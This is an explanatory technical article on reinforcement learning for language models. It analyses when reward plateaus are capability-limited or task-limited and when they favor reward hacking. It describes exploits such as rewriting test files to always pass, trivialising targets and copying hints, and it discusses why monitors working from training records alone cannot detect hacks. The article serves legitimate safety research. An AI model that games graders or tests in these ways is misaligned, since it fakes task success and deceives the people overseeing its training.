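# Capability-Limited and Task-Limited Plateaus in Reinforcement Learning, and When They Favor Reward Hacking

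## Background: reward, capability and three different ceilings

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things, scoring the attempts, and making high-scoring behavior more likely. In large language models, it comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into fine-tuning on instructions, tuning toward human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last is the newest, and it suits mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the result.

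People running such a training job watch the reward curve, which plots the average score of the model's attempts against training steps. The curve often rises quickly, then slows and flattens. A flat curve may mean that the tasks offer no more reward for legitimate solutions, or that the model can't currently earn the reward that remains. The two cases need different remedies and may carry different risks, because graders make mistakes, and a model that is missing much of the available reward can gain more from those mistakes than one that already earns almost all of it.

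### Learning from graded attempts

The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response. A *rollout* is one attempt sampled from the policy, such as a worked answer to a math problem or a long session in which an agent edits files and runs commands. The *grader*, which many papers call a verifier, assigns each rollout a reward, most often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and sorts graders by what they do: some compare a final answer with an answer key, some run the submitted code against tests, and some are language models that read and judge the response.

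Many current methods sample a group of rollouts for the same task, grade them, and compute a *group-relative advantage* for each: its reward minus the group's average, sometimes divided by the group's standard deviation. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained on 48 math problems at a time, with 16 rollouts for each. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one an advantage of −0.25 (about 1.73 and −0.58 after the division). The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, when all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

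This arithmetic does not depend on how a rollout obtained its reward. Gupta and Joshi note that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

### Reward hacking

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as learning to cheat on tasks instead of completing them as intended. They add that the industry has no general solution to it. An *exploit* is a response that earns reward by cheating.

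*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a particularly simple example. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them with ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It works with two files: solution.py, which states the problem and leaves a blank for the expression, and test.py, which checks the result. The model is supposed to fill in the blank, but it can also rewrite test.py so that the check always returns True, or change the target in solution.py to something trivial. The tests pass in all of these cases, and the reward is 1. Because the arithmetic is easy to verify separately, the researchers also compute a true reward that the model never sees during training. They count a rollout as a hack when the training reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

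An exploit doesn't have to involve tampering. A test suite with gaps accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out over many rollouts as a random one would. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes such a gap as a standing reward for that program. It also cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Judging models also have gaps. Gupta and Joshi mention judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

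Graders also reject correct work, which lowers the reward that honest work can earn. A checker that compares strings may treat "0.5" as wrong when the answer key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, four setups of common math checkers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples of both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections from a single collection of training environments, where leaked answers let an agent collect reward for unfinished tasks while wrong reference answers and buggy checks gave correct solutions no reward.

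### Three ceilings and two kinds of saturation

A reward curve can therefore run into three different levels.

The lowest ceiling is the level that the present model and training method can reach. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the training run and taking its *asymptote*, the value the curve approaches as compute increases. Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data, and they found that different training methods level off at different heights.

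The next ceiling up is the *task ceiling*, the highest reward any policy could earn by doing the task as intended. It depends on the tasks and the grader, and is the same for weak and strong models. The highest ceiling is the *grader maximum*, the most reward a policy could get by any means, including exploits. With pass-or-fail rewards and an exploit that works on every task, the grader maximum is 1.

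The *honest success rate* is the share of rollouts that earn reward by doing the task as intended. A run shows *policy-relative saturation*, or a capability-limited plateau, when the present model and training method keep this rate from rising further before it reaches the task ceiling. It shows *task-absolute saturation*, or a task-limited plateau, when the rate stops rising because it has reached the task ceiling. Neither saturation label is standard. Researchers write about plateaus, asymptotes and ceilings, often without specifying which level the curve has reached.

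Both definitions concern honest reward, but the chart usually plots total reward, which includes both honest and exploited reward. Total reward could stay at 0.60 while reward from honest solutions falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and reward from exploits grows from zero to 0.10.

Capability also depends on how a model was trained. When we say a policy cannot solve a problem, we mean that the model does not solve it after training with a particular method, dataset and amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates what performance developers can expect after post-training from a given amount of pretraining compute, then checks whether limits fitted to older models still hold as training recipes change.

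A test in *RLVP* (2026) produced a clear capability-limited plateau, even though the missing skill was only opening a file. To write to a protected file, an agent first had to read an access-control file and request permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt, so no rollout earned credit for reading it, and every method that relied on reward alone ended at zero. The paper concludes that the model has to learn the behavior by imitation before reward can strengthen it.

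### An invented example: 100 coding problems

Suppose a training set holds 100 coding problems. The tests are sound for 95 of them, but the other 5 have faulty tests that no correct program passes. A policy that solved every problem as intended would score 0.95, which is the task ceiling. A policy could also use an exploit, a few lines of code that make the test runner report success whatever the program does. The exploit passes all 100 problems, so the grader maximum is 1.00.

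Suppose two policies have not produced the exploit so far. One has plateaued at an honest success rate of 0.60, and exploitation could increase its reward by 0.40. The other has reached the task ceiling, and exploitation could increase its reward by only 0.05.

Write *h* for the honest success rate, *T* for the task ceiling and *M* for the grader maximum. The reward left for exploitation is then

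*M* − *h* = (*T* − *h*) + (*M* − *T*).

For the stuck policy this is 0.35 + 0.05. A better policy could get the 0.35 without cheating, but the 0.05 is available only by cheating. At the task ceiling the first term is zero. The same split applies to individual problems. Suppose the stuck policy always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40. The exploit gains nothing on the 60, since the reward is 1 either way, but it raises the reward on the other 40. For the policy at the ceiling, it raises the reward on only 5.

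Eight times as much reward is only a larger opportunity, because an exploit that never appears in a rollout earns nothing, just like the access request in the protected-file test. A policy too weak to solve the problems may also be too weak to find the exploit. The *onset* of hacking in a run is the training step at which exploits reach a stated share of rollouts, such as a tenth or a half, and some runs never reach that share.

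The example also assumes that few of the grader's tests are wrong. If 40 of the 100 problems had wrong tests instead of 5, the task ceiling would drop to 0.60. A policy at that ceiling could earn no more reward honestly, but the exploit would still add 0.40. Task-absolute saturation therefore leaves little room for exploitation only when the grader rejects little correct work. Unlike the capability-limited policy at 0.60, this policy could not shrink the gap by getting better at coding.

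### Why the plateaus look the same

The reward curves for all of these runs rise and then flatten. The height of the plateau, whether 0.60 or 0.95, is little help in identifying which ceiling a run has reached unless people already know the task ceiling, which they rarely do.

Standard measures of saturation don't help much here. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) dates saturation from the first step at which the average reward comes within 1 percent of the run's highest value. This is a sensible way to identify when a curve flattened, but it compares the run only with itself. In the same experiments, the researchers trained a Llama model on math problems with 0 to 90 percent of the answers deliberately corrupted, and the training reward curves stayed close together throughout. They interpret this as overfitting to the wrong labels,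 which the reward curve alone would not have revealed.

The run may also have plateaued near the maximum reward the grader can give. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tracks the grader's reward and the true reward separately. It describes runs in which the grader's reward quickly saturates while true performance settles below the level that training with a correct grader reaches.

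Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the record of a run is not enough to establish whether it contains hacks. They observe that the training objective depends only on how often the grader accepts responses, regardless of how many accepted responses are correct and how many are hacks. Changing which accepted responses count as correct doesn't change the information available to the trainer, so no monitor working only from prompts, responses and grader verdicts can distinguish a run with hacks from one without them. Their model assumes that the grader never rejects correct work, so it doesn't cover the five broken problems in the example. Detecting hacks requires outside information about correctness, which can be obtained, for instance, by checking a sample of accepted responses.

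Outside information, such as another model's score, can sometimes identify the ceiling too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions by searching, with a reward only for correct final answers. Reward climbed, then went flat around step 2000, below the score of a smaller published agent that this one was meant to beat. Since another policy had done better on the task, the plateau could not be the task ceiling. If no better score exists, a plateau may still be capability-limited.

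The slower way is to inspect the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) did this for a benchmark of 500 real software problems, on which the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. (A benchmark tests finished models, but the ceilings work the same way.) Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. In 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, flaws in the tests or descriptions made the problem extremely difficult or impossible. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. These flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, which would put the task ceiling somewhere near 84 percent.

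That estimate is only approximate, though, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning drew on remembered release notes for the parameter that the hidden tests required, and it is debatable whether that counts as honest work.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Models had still reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent, so at least about a tenth of the tasks must have been both broken and passed. Some broken tasks had overly strict tests that reject correct work, while others had tests with such low coverage that they accept incomplete fixes. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100 percent therefore does not give the task ceiling.

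That leaves two questions. The first is what, if anything, raises a capability-limited plateau, whether more compute, another training method, different data or a stronger starting model. The second is whether exploiting the grader is the easiest way to get more reward while such a plateau lasts. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write programs for graphics chips, answers yes to the second. It argues that hacking typically emerges when a model's abilities fall short of the task, because the hacked programs are then likely to be the only ones that earn any reward. The team therefore switched to a more capable model, but still found some hacking.

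## Theory: when learning stops and when an exploit takes over

*Kevin* argues that hacking emerges when hacked programs are the only ones likely to earn reward. This partly follows from the arithmetic of group-relative training, which also explains why learning fades on tasks that a policy can't yet do. But under the same arithmetic, an exploit that would earn high reward can stay rare for a long time or never appear.

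### When a group of rollouts teaches nothing

Let *p* be the policy's honest success rate on one pass-or-fail task, and suppose for now that it never produces an exploit. The trainer samples *n* rollouts. All of them pass with probability *p*ⁿ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Either way every advantage is zero, so the group teaches the policy something only if the results differ, which happens with probability

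1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For groups of 16, this is almost 1 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.56 when *p* is 0.05, and about 0.15 when *p* is 0.01. The formula is symmetric in success and failure, so it also gives about 0.15 when *p* is 0.99. The signal fades both on tasks that are far too hard and on tasks that the policy has solved, but more honest reward is available only on the hard ones.

*DRIFT* (2026), which describes a training method that sorts problems by difficulty, treats success rates from 0.2 to 0.8 as the reliable range. By the formula, at least 83.2 percent of groups of eight in this range give mixed results, with the minimum at either edge.

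Real problem sets contain many tasks outside that range. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses records of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each of 215,608 math problems. With groups of 16 rollouts, about 32 percent of the groups would give no learning signal. Larger groups reduce this share, but it is still 17 percent with groups of 64. The model failed every attempt on 4.0 percent of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7.2 percent. A success rate of exactly zero gives no signal at any group size, but failing all 64 attempts doesn't prove that the rate is zero, because a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would do so about half the time.

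The model also learns more from some mixed groups than from others. For GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method of this kind, Bay and Yearick prove that the update from one group equals the standard deviation of its rewards times a contrast between its passing and failing rollouts. If *k* of *n* rollouts pass, the standard deviation is √(*k*(*n* − *k*))/*n*. With 16 rollouts, that is 0.5 for 8 passes and 0.24 for 1 or 15. The result is exact for the first update on fresh rollouts, without the extra penalties and limits that trainers usually add.

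Low reward variation shrinks updates even without grouping. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected update for an input becomes tiny whenever the rewards for that input barely vary, even if the average reward is far below the best possible. Their upper bound on the update's size scales with the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The same holds for PPO, an older method that doesn't compare rollouts within a group.

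They also looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets. Three contained many inputs with low and nearly constant reward, and reinforcement learning did little for those inputs. Raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random was not enough to fix this. A short phase of imitation beforehand worked much better. On some datasets, imitating good outputs for 1 percent of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after imitation on all inputs. The models, GPT-2 and T5, are very small by current standards, but the proof doesn't depend on model size, and the protected-file agent needed the same kind of remedy.

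The fading can coincide with a flat curve. *PAPO* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-7B run in which the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent as accuracy leveled off. That share includes both tasks the policy always solved and tasks it never solved, so it doesn't show which kind of ceiling the run reached. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the share of uniform groups rose because the simulated policy mastered its problems. *VeriGate* (2026), however, reports that many prompts still earned no reward after a full pass through the training data.

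Counting all-fail and all-pass groups separately therefore helps tell the two plateaus apart. A high number of all-fail groups suggests missing capability or broken tasks, while a high number of all-pass groups suggests solved tasks, unless the policy is using an exploit.

### One exploit among sixteen rollouts

Now suppose one of the 16 rollouts is an exploit that earns a reward of 1, the same as an honest success. If *k* of *n* rollouts earn reward, each of those *k* has an advantage of √((*n* − *k*)/*k*) after division by the standard deviation. The exploit's advantage therefore shrinks as the number of honest successes in its group grows.

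| The other 15 rollouts | Exploit's advantage before division | After division |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0.94 | 3.87 |
| 8 honest successes, 7 failures | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| All honest successes | 0 | 0 |

If one of 16 rollouts uses the exploit and the other 15 fail, the update pushes only toward the exploit. If eight of the others succeed honestly, the exploit gets a push of 0.88, less than a quarter of what it gets when all the others fail. Each honest success also gets 0.88, so honest work receives eight ninths of the positive push. If all 16 rollouts earn reward, there is no push.

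The division accounts for part of the difference. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the division inflates the advantage of a rare rewarded rollout in proportion to √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the share of rollouts that earn reward. This value grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but it can't exceed 3.87 in a group of 16. Even without the division, an exploit that is the only rewarded rollout in its group gets about twice the advantage of an exploit that shares its group with eight honest successes.

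In the earlier example of 100 coding problems, suppose that both policies begin to produce the exploit once in every 1,000 rollouts, whatever the problem. The stuck policy never solves 40 of the problems, and on those it will produce a group with an exploit and no honest success about twice in every three passes through the training set. The policy at the task ceiling can produce such a group only on the 5 problems with faulty tests, and will do so about once in every 13 passes.

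On a capability-limited plateau of this kind, training therefore strongly reinforces any exploit that the policy samples on an unsolved task. At a true ceiling, it does so only where the exploit earns more reward than an honest solution, as on the 5 problems whose tests reject every correct program.

A slightly higher reward can be enough for an exploit to take over. Suppose the grader gives partial credit, and 15 honest programs score 0.95 each while one exploit scores 1.00. The exploit's advantage is only 0.047 before dividing by the group's standard deviation but 3.87 after, the same as if the 15 honest programs had failed. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives a payoff threshold for a related contest, and the division moves that threshold too.

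An average reward of 0.60 can also arise when the policy solves every problem about 60 percent of the time. A typical group then has nine or ten honest successes, and an exploit among them has an advantage of about 0.8. Nearly all groups are mixed, so the policy also gets a strong signal from honest solutions, and something other than uniform groups must be causing the plateau. The exploit's advantage depends on how success is spread across tasks, which the average reward doesn't show.

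The grader gives the same reward to a first honest solution, and the 3.87 then helps a stuck policy learn. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Dropping the division weakens the push toward a lone exploit, but it also slows honest learning on hard tasks. The simulation gave each problem its own parameter and contained no exploits, so it can't show which effect would be larger in a language model.

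*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) comes closer by training a model on one problem at a time. The model learned little from hard problems on which every rollout failed. When it did start to earn reward on a hard problem, the updates could be large, and they sometimes reinforced a lucky answer, a shortcut or a quirk of the grader. The model also had to move much further from its starting point to earn high reward on a hard problem than on an easy or medium one. Training on some hard problems improved performance on other tasks, but training on many of them sharply reduced it, sometimes to below its level before training.

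### Three meanings of "cheapest path"

When people call an exploit the "cheapest path to reward," they may mean that it has the highest expected reward per attempt, that each update shifts the policy most toward it, or that the policy is most likely to sample it. A behavior that fits one of these meanings may not fit the others.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, model a policy as a mixture of fixed strategies and let training change only how often it uses each one. They prove that, under exact and continuous gradient ascent, all the probability eventually goes to the strategies with the highest expected reward, no matter how rare those strategies were at first, as long as their initial probability was above zero. If two strategies tie for the highest expected reward, the probability of the one that started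 out more likely keeps growing relative to the other's.

At a capability-limited plateau where honest work succeeds 60 percent of the time, an exploit that always works eventually takes over. If honest work always succeeds, as at a task-limited plateau, it earns the same reward as the exploit, and its share grows relative to the exploit's if it was more common to begin with.

However, the long run can be very long. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, considers a policy that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly and has an exploit that always works. In this toy model, the average push toward a strategy is its advantage times the probability that the policy samples it.

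An exploit can earn more reward than an honest attempt and still be reinforced less, because it is rare. Suppose that half of all rollouts are honest attempts that earn 0.8, one in a thousand is an exploit that earns 1, and the rest fail and earn 0. The average reward is then 0.401, so the exploit has an advantage of 0.599 and an honest attempt has an advantage of 0.399. Multiplied by frequency, the push toward honest attempts is more than 300 times as strong as the push toward the exploit.

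Later in the run, the failing approach has disappeared and 999 in 1,000 rollouts are honest attempts. The average reward is now just above 0.8, so an honest attempt scores very slightly below average, while the exploit's advantage is still about 0.2. Training therefore moves probability from honest work to the exploit. The exploit had the highest expected reward all along, but it started to displace honest work only after honest reward had flattened.

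Geodesic also simulated training with a limited number of sampled rollouts. In these simulations, some starting points that seemed safe under exact updates ended with the exploit, because the policy happened to sample it early and the updates reinforced it.

The theoretical model probably overstates how much honest work the exploit would displace. It treats honest work as a single strategy that earns 0.8 on average, so the policy has to choose between working honestly on every task and cheating on every task. A language model can work honestly on the tasks it can do and cheat on the others. With group-relative advantages, the exploit gains nothing on tasks that the policy always solves, so training directly favors selective cheating. Whether cheating then spreads to the easier tasks depends on how the language model generalizes, which this kind of theoretical model leaves out.

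Whether an exploit takes over also depends on the chance of sampling it, since training can't reinforce a response that never appears. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, measured how much a low starting frequency slows an exploit in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The researchers asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and reached 47.7 percent after 100 steps, when the run ended.

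Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays an exploit but does not prevent it. The evidence for the rarest exploits is thin, though. The starting percentages are all consistent with a sample of 640 stories, and if that was the sample size, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story. Using an odd word is also far easier than most exploits. If an exploit requires five unusual steps, and the policy takes each with a probability of 1 percent, it will produce the whole sequence about once in ten billion rollouts, so no ordinary run would reinforce it, however high the reward.

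How often a policy hacks at first doesn't determine when the onset of hacking occurs either. *SimHack* (2026) finds that a policy with a higher initial rate of hacking can take much longer to reach onset than one that rarely hacks at first. Even with the same starting policy, changing the task order, the number of rollouts or the learning rate can greatly change when onset occurs.

Prime Intellect proposes three conditions for an exploit to start spreading during training: the policy sometimes produces it, its reward varies within a group, and the signal from the honest task doesn't overwhelm it. The last condition links hacking to plateaus, and the company's comparison of easier and harder versions of one task bears directly on it. All three conditions concern whether the policy samples the exploit and how strongly training reinforces it, so an exploit that meets them can still lose in the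 end if honest work comes to earn more reward.

### When exploits gain on correct answers

So far, each strategy has had its own probability, which training could adjust independently. But a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues work out when such updates shift the accepted responses toward exploits.

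They sort all responses into correct ones, exploits and rejected ones. Let *q* be the exploited share, meaning the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits. Let *C*, *E* and *R* be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, exploits and rejected responses. Each is a direction in which to change the model's parameters so that responses of that type become likelier. Moya and colleagues prove that the exploited share grows exactly when

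(*E* − *C*) · (*C* − *R*) + *q* ‖*E* − *C*‖² > 0.

The first term is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*. *C* − *R* is the direction that favors correct responses over rejected ones, and *E* − *C* is the direction that favors exploits over correct responses. If the two directions partly agree, the leakage is positive, and learning to favor correct responses over rejected ones helps exploits even more than correct responses. For example, a coding policy might learn to read the tests before it starts, which would make correct programs more likely but might help programs that just print the expected outputs even more. Leakage can also be negative, for example if the policy learns to reason through each problem and so relies less on shortcuts.

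The other term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. If the gradients stay the same, it grows with the exploited share, because exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. This can create a feedback loop, but the gradients also change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

The simplest case is a single task with one response of each type, where training adjusts a separate score for each response. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*, so the exploited share grows only when *q* is above one half, which means exploits already outnumber correct responses.

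Whether an exploit's share grows or shrinks depends on how often the policy solves the task honestly. Suppose again that a policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 rollouts on each of two tasks. On a task that it solves honestly 98 percent of the time, exploits make up about 0.1 percent of accepted responses, so their share shrinks. On a task that it solves honestly once in 10,000 rollouts, they make up 91 percent, so their share grows. If the policy never solves the task, the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires some correct responses, but any increase in acceptance then has to come from exploits.

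With shared parameters, the threshold can be below one half. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple choice problem in which exploits initially made up 30 percent of accepted responses. The acceptance rate and the exploits' share both rose, while correctness improved at first and then fell. When exploits started at 10 percent, correctness improved throughout the run, and when they started at 50 percent, correctness fell from the beginning.

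The exploited share of accepted responses can grow whether correctness rises or falls. Suppose the grader accepts 60 percent of responses and a tenth of those are exploits, so that 54 percent of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 80 percent and the exploited share doubles to a fifth, 64 percent are correct, and the policy has improved at the task. If acceptance then rises to 85 percent and the exploited share to two fifths, only 51 percent are correct. Reward rises in both steps, but Moya and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for changes like the second, where correctness falls.

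They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on rewriting a string of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was an exploit. They first trained the model on demonstrations that included as many exploits as correct answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. Afterward, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of test responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The result is good evidence that a common exploit can displace correct answers that earn the same reward, but the experiment did not test how a rare exploit becomes common.

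The theorem assumes that the grader never changes and never rejects correct work, and that training follows *gradient flow*, which means exact updates in infinitely small steps. Real training uses a limited number of rollouts and larger steps, and often divides advantages by the standard deviation, so chance and rarity matter more than in the theorem. If the grader does reject some correct responses, the growth condition still holds when *C* refers only to the correct responses that it accepts.

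### Why the training record can't settle the matter

No monitor can find exploits from the training record alone. The proof compares two imaginary runs with the same starting policy, tasks, grader and random choices. In one run, every response the grader accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted responses are exploits. The first batch of rollouts and the grader's verdicts on it are identical in both runs, so the first update is identical too, and the same holds for every later batch. Because the records match, a monitor that uses only the records must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help, because its detection rate in the run with exploits equals its false-alarm rate in the other.

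Knowing that exploits exist isn't enough for a monitor to tell which accepted responses are correct. Moya and colleagues compare a run that has both correct responses and exploits with one in which the correct and exploit labels on all accepted responses are swapped. The records again match, so a monitor's guess about whether a given accepted response is correct will be wrong in one of the two runs.

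Because of the same swap, no adjustment to training is guaranteed to fix exploits, since one that reduces exploits in one run reduces correct responses in the other. This includes the common penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how much the policy changes but doesn't ensure that it improves.

These proofs cover guarantees that must hold no matter what the correct answers are. A monitor that uses information about the task can do better, for instance by detecting that a program never reads its input.

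In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to steer the updates away from exploits. Correctness on the test prompts was then 95.2 percent instead of 2.2 percent.

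## Training curves: plateaus that moved when the method changed

A flat reward curve alone is not enough to tell whether a run is limited by capability or by the task, but researchers can change the training method and see whether reward rises again. Suppose the honest success rate is stuck at *h*₁, and a new method raises it to *h*₂ on the same tasks with the same grader. No policy can honestly exceed the task ceiling *T*, so *h*₁ < *h*₂ ≤ *T*, and the first plateau was capability-limited.

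### Fitting the level a run approaches

The largest set of such tests comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of it training a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor.) Every 100 steps they tested the policy on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the pass rate with the formula

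*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *R*(*C*) is the pass rate after compute *C*. *A* is the asymptote. *C*_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, the formula closely predicted the next 50,000. Khatri and colleagues also ran the same method three times. *A* varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

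That margin covers chance differences between runs but not the choice of formula. The team also fitted the long training run with a power law, the usual curve in pretraining research, which put the asymptote at 1.0 even though the run was leveling off near 0.65. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power-law estimate to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 with or without those hours.

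*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same kind of sigmoid to compare training methods. Its fitted asymptotes were also stable, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percent over 100 fits, but the researchers write that they can't know the true asymptote. They use the fits to supplement long runs.

### What raised the asymptote

One of the largest changes in *A*, the fitted asymptote, came when Khatri and colleagues reduced rounding error by switching the model's final layer to 32-bit numbers, which raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. In these runs, some processors generate rollouts while others update the policy, and the two groups use different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. The policy also keeps changing during rollouts. To correct for these differences, the update weights each piece of text by the ratio of its current probability to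 its probability when it was generated, and small numerical errors distort that ratio.

Both runs used the same model, problems and grader. The missing 0.09 was therefore always attainable by solving problems correctly, assuming the grader did not accept more wrong answers in the second run than in the first.

Both figures are fitted values, though, and the early comparisons used fairly short runs. Most lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some methods became unstable after that, and the run with the precision fix lasted about 6,000. The 0.02 margin comes from the stable final method and may be too narrow for these less stable runs, but the change is more than four times that margin.

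Changing the loss function, which turns advantages into an update, also moved the asymptote by a large margin. The older loss, DAPO, stops learning from a piece of text once its probability ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. CISPO caps the ratio but keeps learning from the text, and it approached a higher asymptote. Changing DAPO's cutoff for the ratio also changed its asymptote.

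Khatri and colleagues then combined their best choices into a method called ScaleRL and varied the scale of training. The last column of the table below shows the result of putting their fitted values into the formula.

| ScaleRL run | Asymptote *A* | *C*_mid (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, 14,000-token responses, 768 rollouts per update | 0.610 | 2,542 | 93% |
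| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 44% |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 46% |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 80% |

Longer responses and larger batches raised the asymptote but slowed early progress. Each change more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway. A team with a small budget could easily prefer the standard settings and later plateau at a lower level.

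The larger model gives the clearest evidence about the task ceiling. It surpassed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so the 8B model's plateau near 0.61 must have been below the ceiling. The evidence from longer responses is less clear because some problems may need more than 14,000 tokens of work. If the length limit counts as part of the task, raising it may have raised the task ceiling too.

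Better pretraining can also improve the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares performance after reinforcement learning with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss went with better performance, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99, and the relationship was strongest at the highest levels of reinforcement learning compute. Only the runs with a 20-million-parameter model had enough data for a full sigmoid fit, and in those runs pretraining loss also predicted the asymptote. Evidence about asymptotes from such a small model is limited, but it is consistent with the Llama-4 result.

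### Choices that mattered less in combination

Khatri and colleagues also tested ScaleRL by undoing one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most of these leave-one-out runs reached the same asymptote as the full method, within the 0.02 margin, and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Going back to DAPO, for instance, lowered the fitted *B* from 2.01 to 1.77 but left *A* about the same. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model.

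If the precision fix had the same effect in every method, removing it should have lowered the plateau by about 0.09. It didn't, probably because the fix and CISPO partly address the same problem. The fix makes the probability ratios more accurate, and CISPO is less sensitive to errors in them, so each helps less when the other is already in use. Khatri and colleagues kept the fix because it gave large gains with DAPO-style losses and helped again when they trained Llama-4 Scout.

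These results narrow the claim that training methods have different ceilings. The ceiling depends on the model, data and method together, and the effect of changing any one of them depends on the others. The original comparisons are still good evidence that a poor combination can level off far below what a better one reaches, but they don't show that each improvement will raise the ceiling of a method that is already good.

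One failed change is therefore weak evidence that a plateau is task-limited. If a team's method lacked just one component of ScaleRL, whichever one it was, adding it would barely move the asymptote, and the team might conclude that the problems allowed no score above 0.61. That conclusion would be wrong, because the larger model scored higher on the same problems.

### A stall caused by updates that were too large

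According to the theory of fading signals, a run can stall because its updates become tiny. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes runs in which the policy keeps changing a lot but stops improving.

PPO, the older method, alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and taking many small gradient steps on that batch. Beukman and colleagues treat each cycle as one large step in a noisy search, since a finite batch gives only an estimate of which direction is better. A rough estimate is enough when the policy is far from the best one, but close to it, a large step in a slightly wrong direction overshoots. Repeated overshooting makes the policy bounce around a good solution without settling.

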